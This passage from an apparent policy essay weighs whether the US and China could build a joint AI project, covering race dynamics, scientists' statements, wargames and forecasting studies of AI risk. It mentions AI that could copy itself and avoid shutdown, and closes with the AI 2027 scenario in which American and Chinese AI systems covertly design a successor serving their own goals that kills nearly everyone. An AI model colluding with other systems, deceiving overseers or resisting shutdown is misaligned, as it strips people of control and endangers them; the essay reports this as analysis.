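The disaster could also speed up the race. After a destructive attack by a runaway system, Bessent's argument that the American lead is the best defense could become much more persuasive, and his Chinese counterparts could make the same argument for catching up. If the cause were unclear, each government would probably suspect the other and spend more on its own program.

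### Proof that the lead is vanishing

The worked example partly supports the idea that Trump's stated objection to sharing might disappear along with the American lead. But the reaction to Kimi K3's release in July suggests that politicians may respond differently. The model shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the American ones. In Washington, the debate turned to whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and Bessent floated sanctions against them. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had a similar effect on a larger scale. The United States responded by founding NASA and spending much more on science, rather than offering to share its satellite technology.

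Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If that is right, losing the lead could end the modest cooperation that exists now. China would also have less reason to join a project once it had caught up. The best moment for a deal may be when both countries think neither can win. A close race doesn't necessarily persuade them of that, because each may think one more effort will put it ahead.

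### Scientific agreement

Scientists from the two countries already agree on a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who attended a March 2024 meeting in Beijing or signed its statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In 2025 Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy papers and company documents in their original languages. They also found moderate to strong overlap in concerns such as the reliability and transparency of AI systems.

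To support a joint project, leaders would need to hear from their own scientists that the next generation of models was likely to escape control, and that building it more slowly would help. Researchers don't agree on that even within one country. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is a remarkable level of concern, but researchers are still divided enough that leaders can choose the experts they prefer.

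Xiao describes another obstacle, which she calls an "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials make the decisions. She also writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that taking part in joint discussions could make later travel harder.

A convincing scientific warning could backfire. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter helped start the American atomic program. If scientists reported that a new kind of AI could outwit its makers, both governments would also learn how powerful it was, and some officials would read the report mainly as a description of a weapon.

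### A credible threat of attack

A Chinese threat to attack American data centers would make sharing more attractive only if Washington believed it, so China would probably have to make the threat fairly explicit. But an explicit threat would also provoke the people China wanted to persuade.

The target could respond by hiding and protecting its program. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons program with far more people and money. A threatened AI power might also rush to finish before the attack. An American president who offered to share under threat would have to explain to Congress why he had given in.

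### Exercises and surveys

Several groups have tried to anticipate how leaders might behave. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise started by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, players act as governments and AI companies, including American and Chinese ones, and decide over several rounds what to develop and whom to trust. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the direction of a game, and weak cybersecurity repeatedly mattered.

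These findings fit the argument that an agreement is easier to sign than to keep once the first good chance to defect arises. But they are observations by the people who ran the games, not results from a controlled experiment. Players also have only a few hours and no voters to answer to, so they may be more willing than a real president to sign a treaty or break one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, has tested whether argument changes minds about AI risk. In 2022 it brought together 169 people. About half were specialists in AI and other dangers, and half were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent months discussing the chances of human extinction and had financial incentives to write persuasive explanations, but the two groups hardly converged. At the end, the median AI specialist put the risk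 of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A follow-up study looked for events that might settle the disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and 11 skeptics, whose median was 0.12 percent. After eight weeks, both groups still held roughly their original views. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap between them.

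If informed people with time to think change their minds so little, argument probably won't persuade politicians with a stake in the race to support a joint project. But politicians respond to events and voters, which the participants in these studies didn't have to worry about. The studies also included no questions about agreements between the United States and China.

### Forecasts of an agreement

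Most public forecasts of such agreements don't include probabilities. Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organization, thinks binding agreements on specific standards will be difficult in the short term and expects more from exchanges between researchers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. All three were discussing measures well short of pooling, so they would presumably consider a joint project even less likely. No forecasting site or expert survey appears to have published a probability for a joint project.

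*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of the AI race, includes a jointly designed AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese AI systems help negotiate a peace deal under which a common successor replaces them both. The two governments believe the successor will enforce the treaty, but the systems have designed it to serve their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction and carries little weight as a forecast, but it raises a problem that proposals for a joint laboratory seldom discuss. If the rivals wait to cooperate until their AI systems are frighteningly capable, they may have to rely on those systems to design and check the project.
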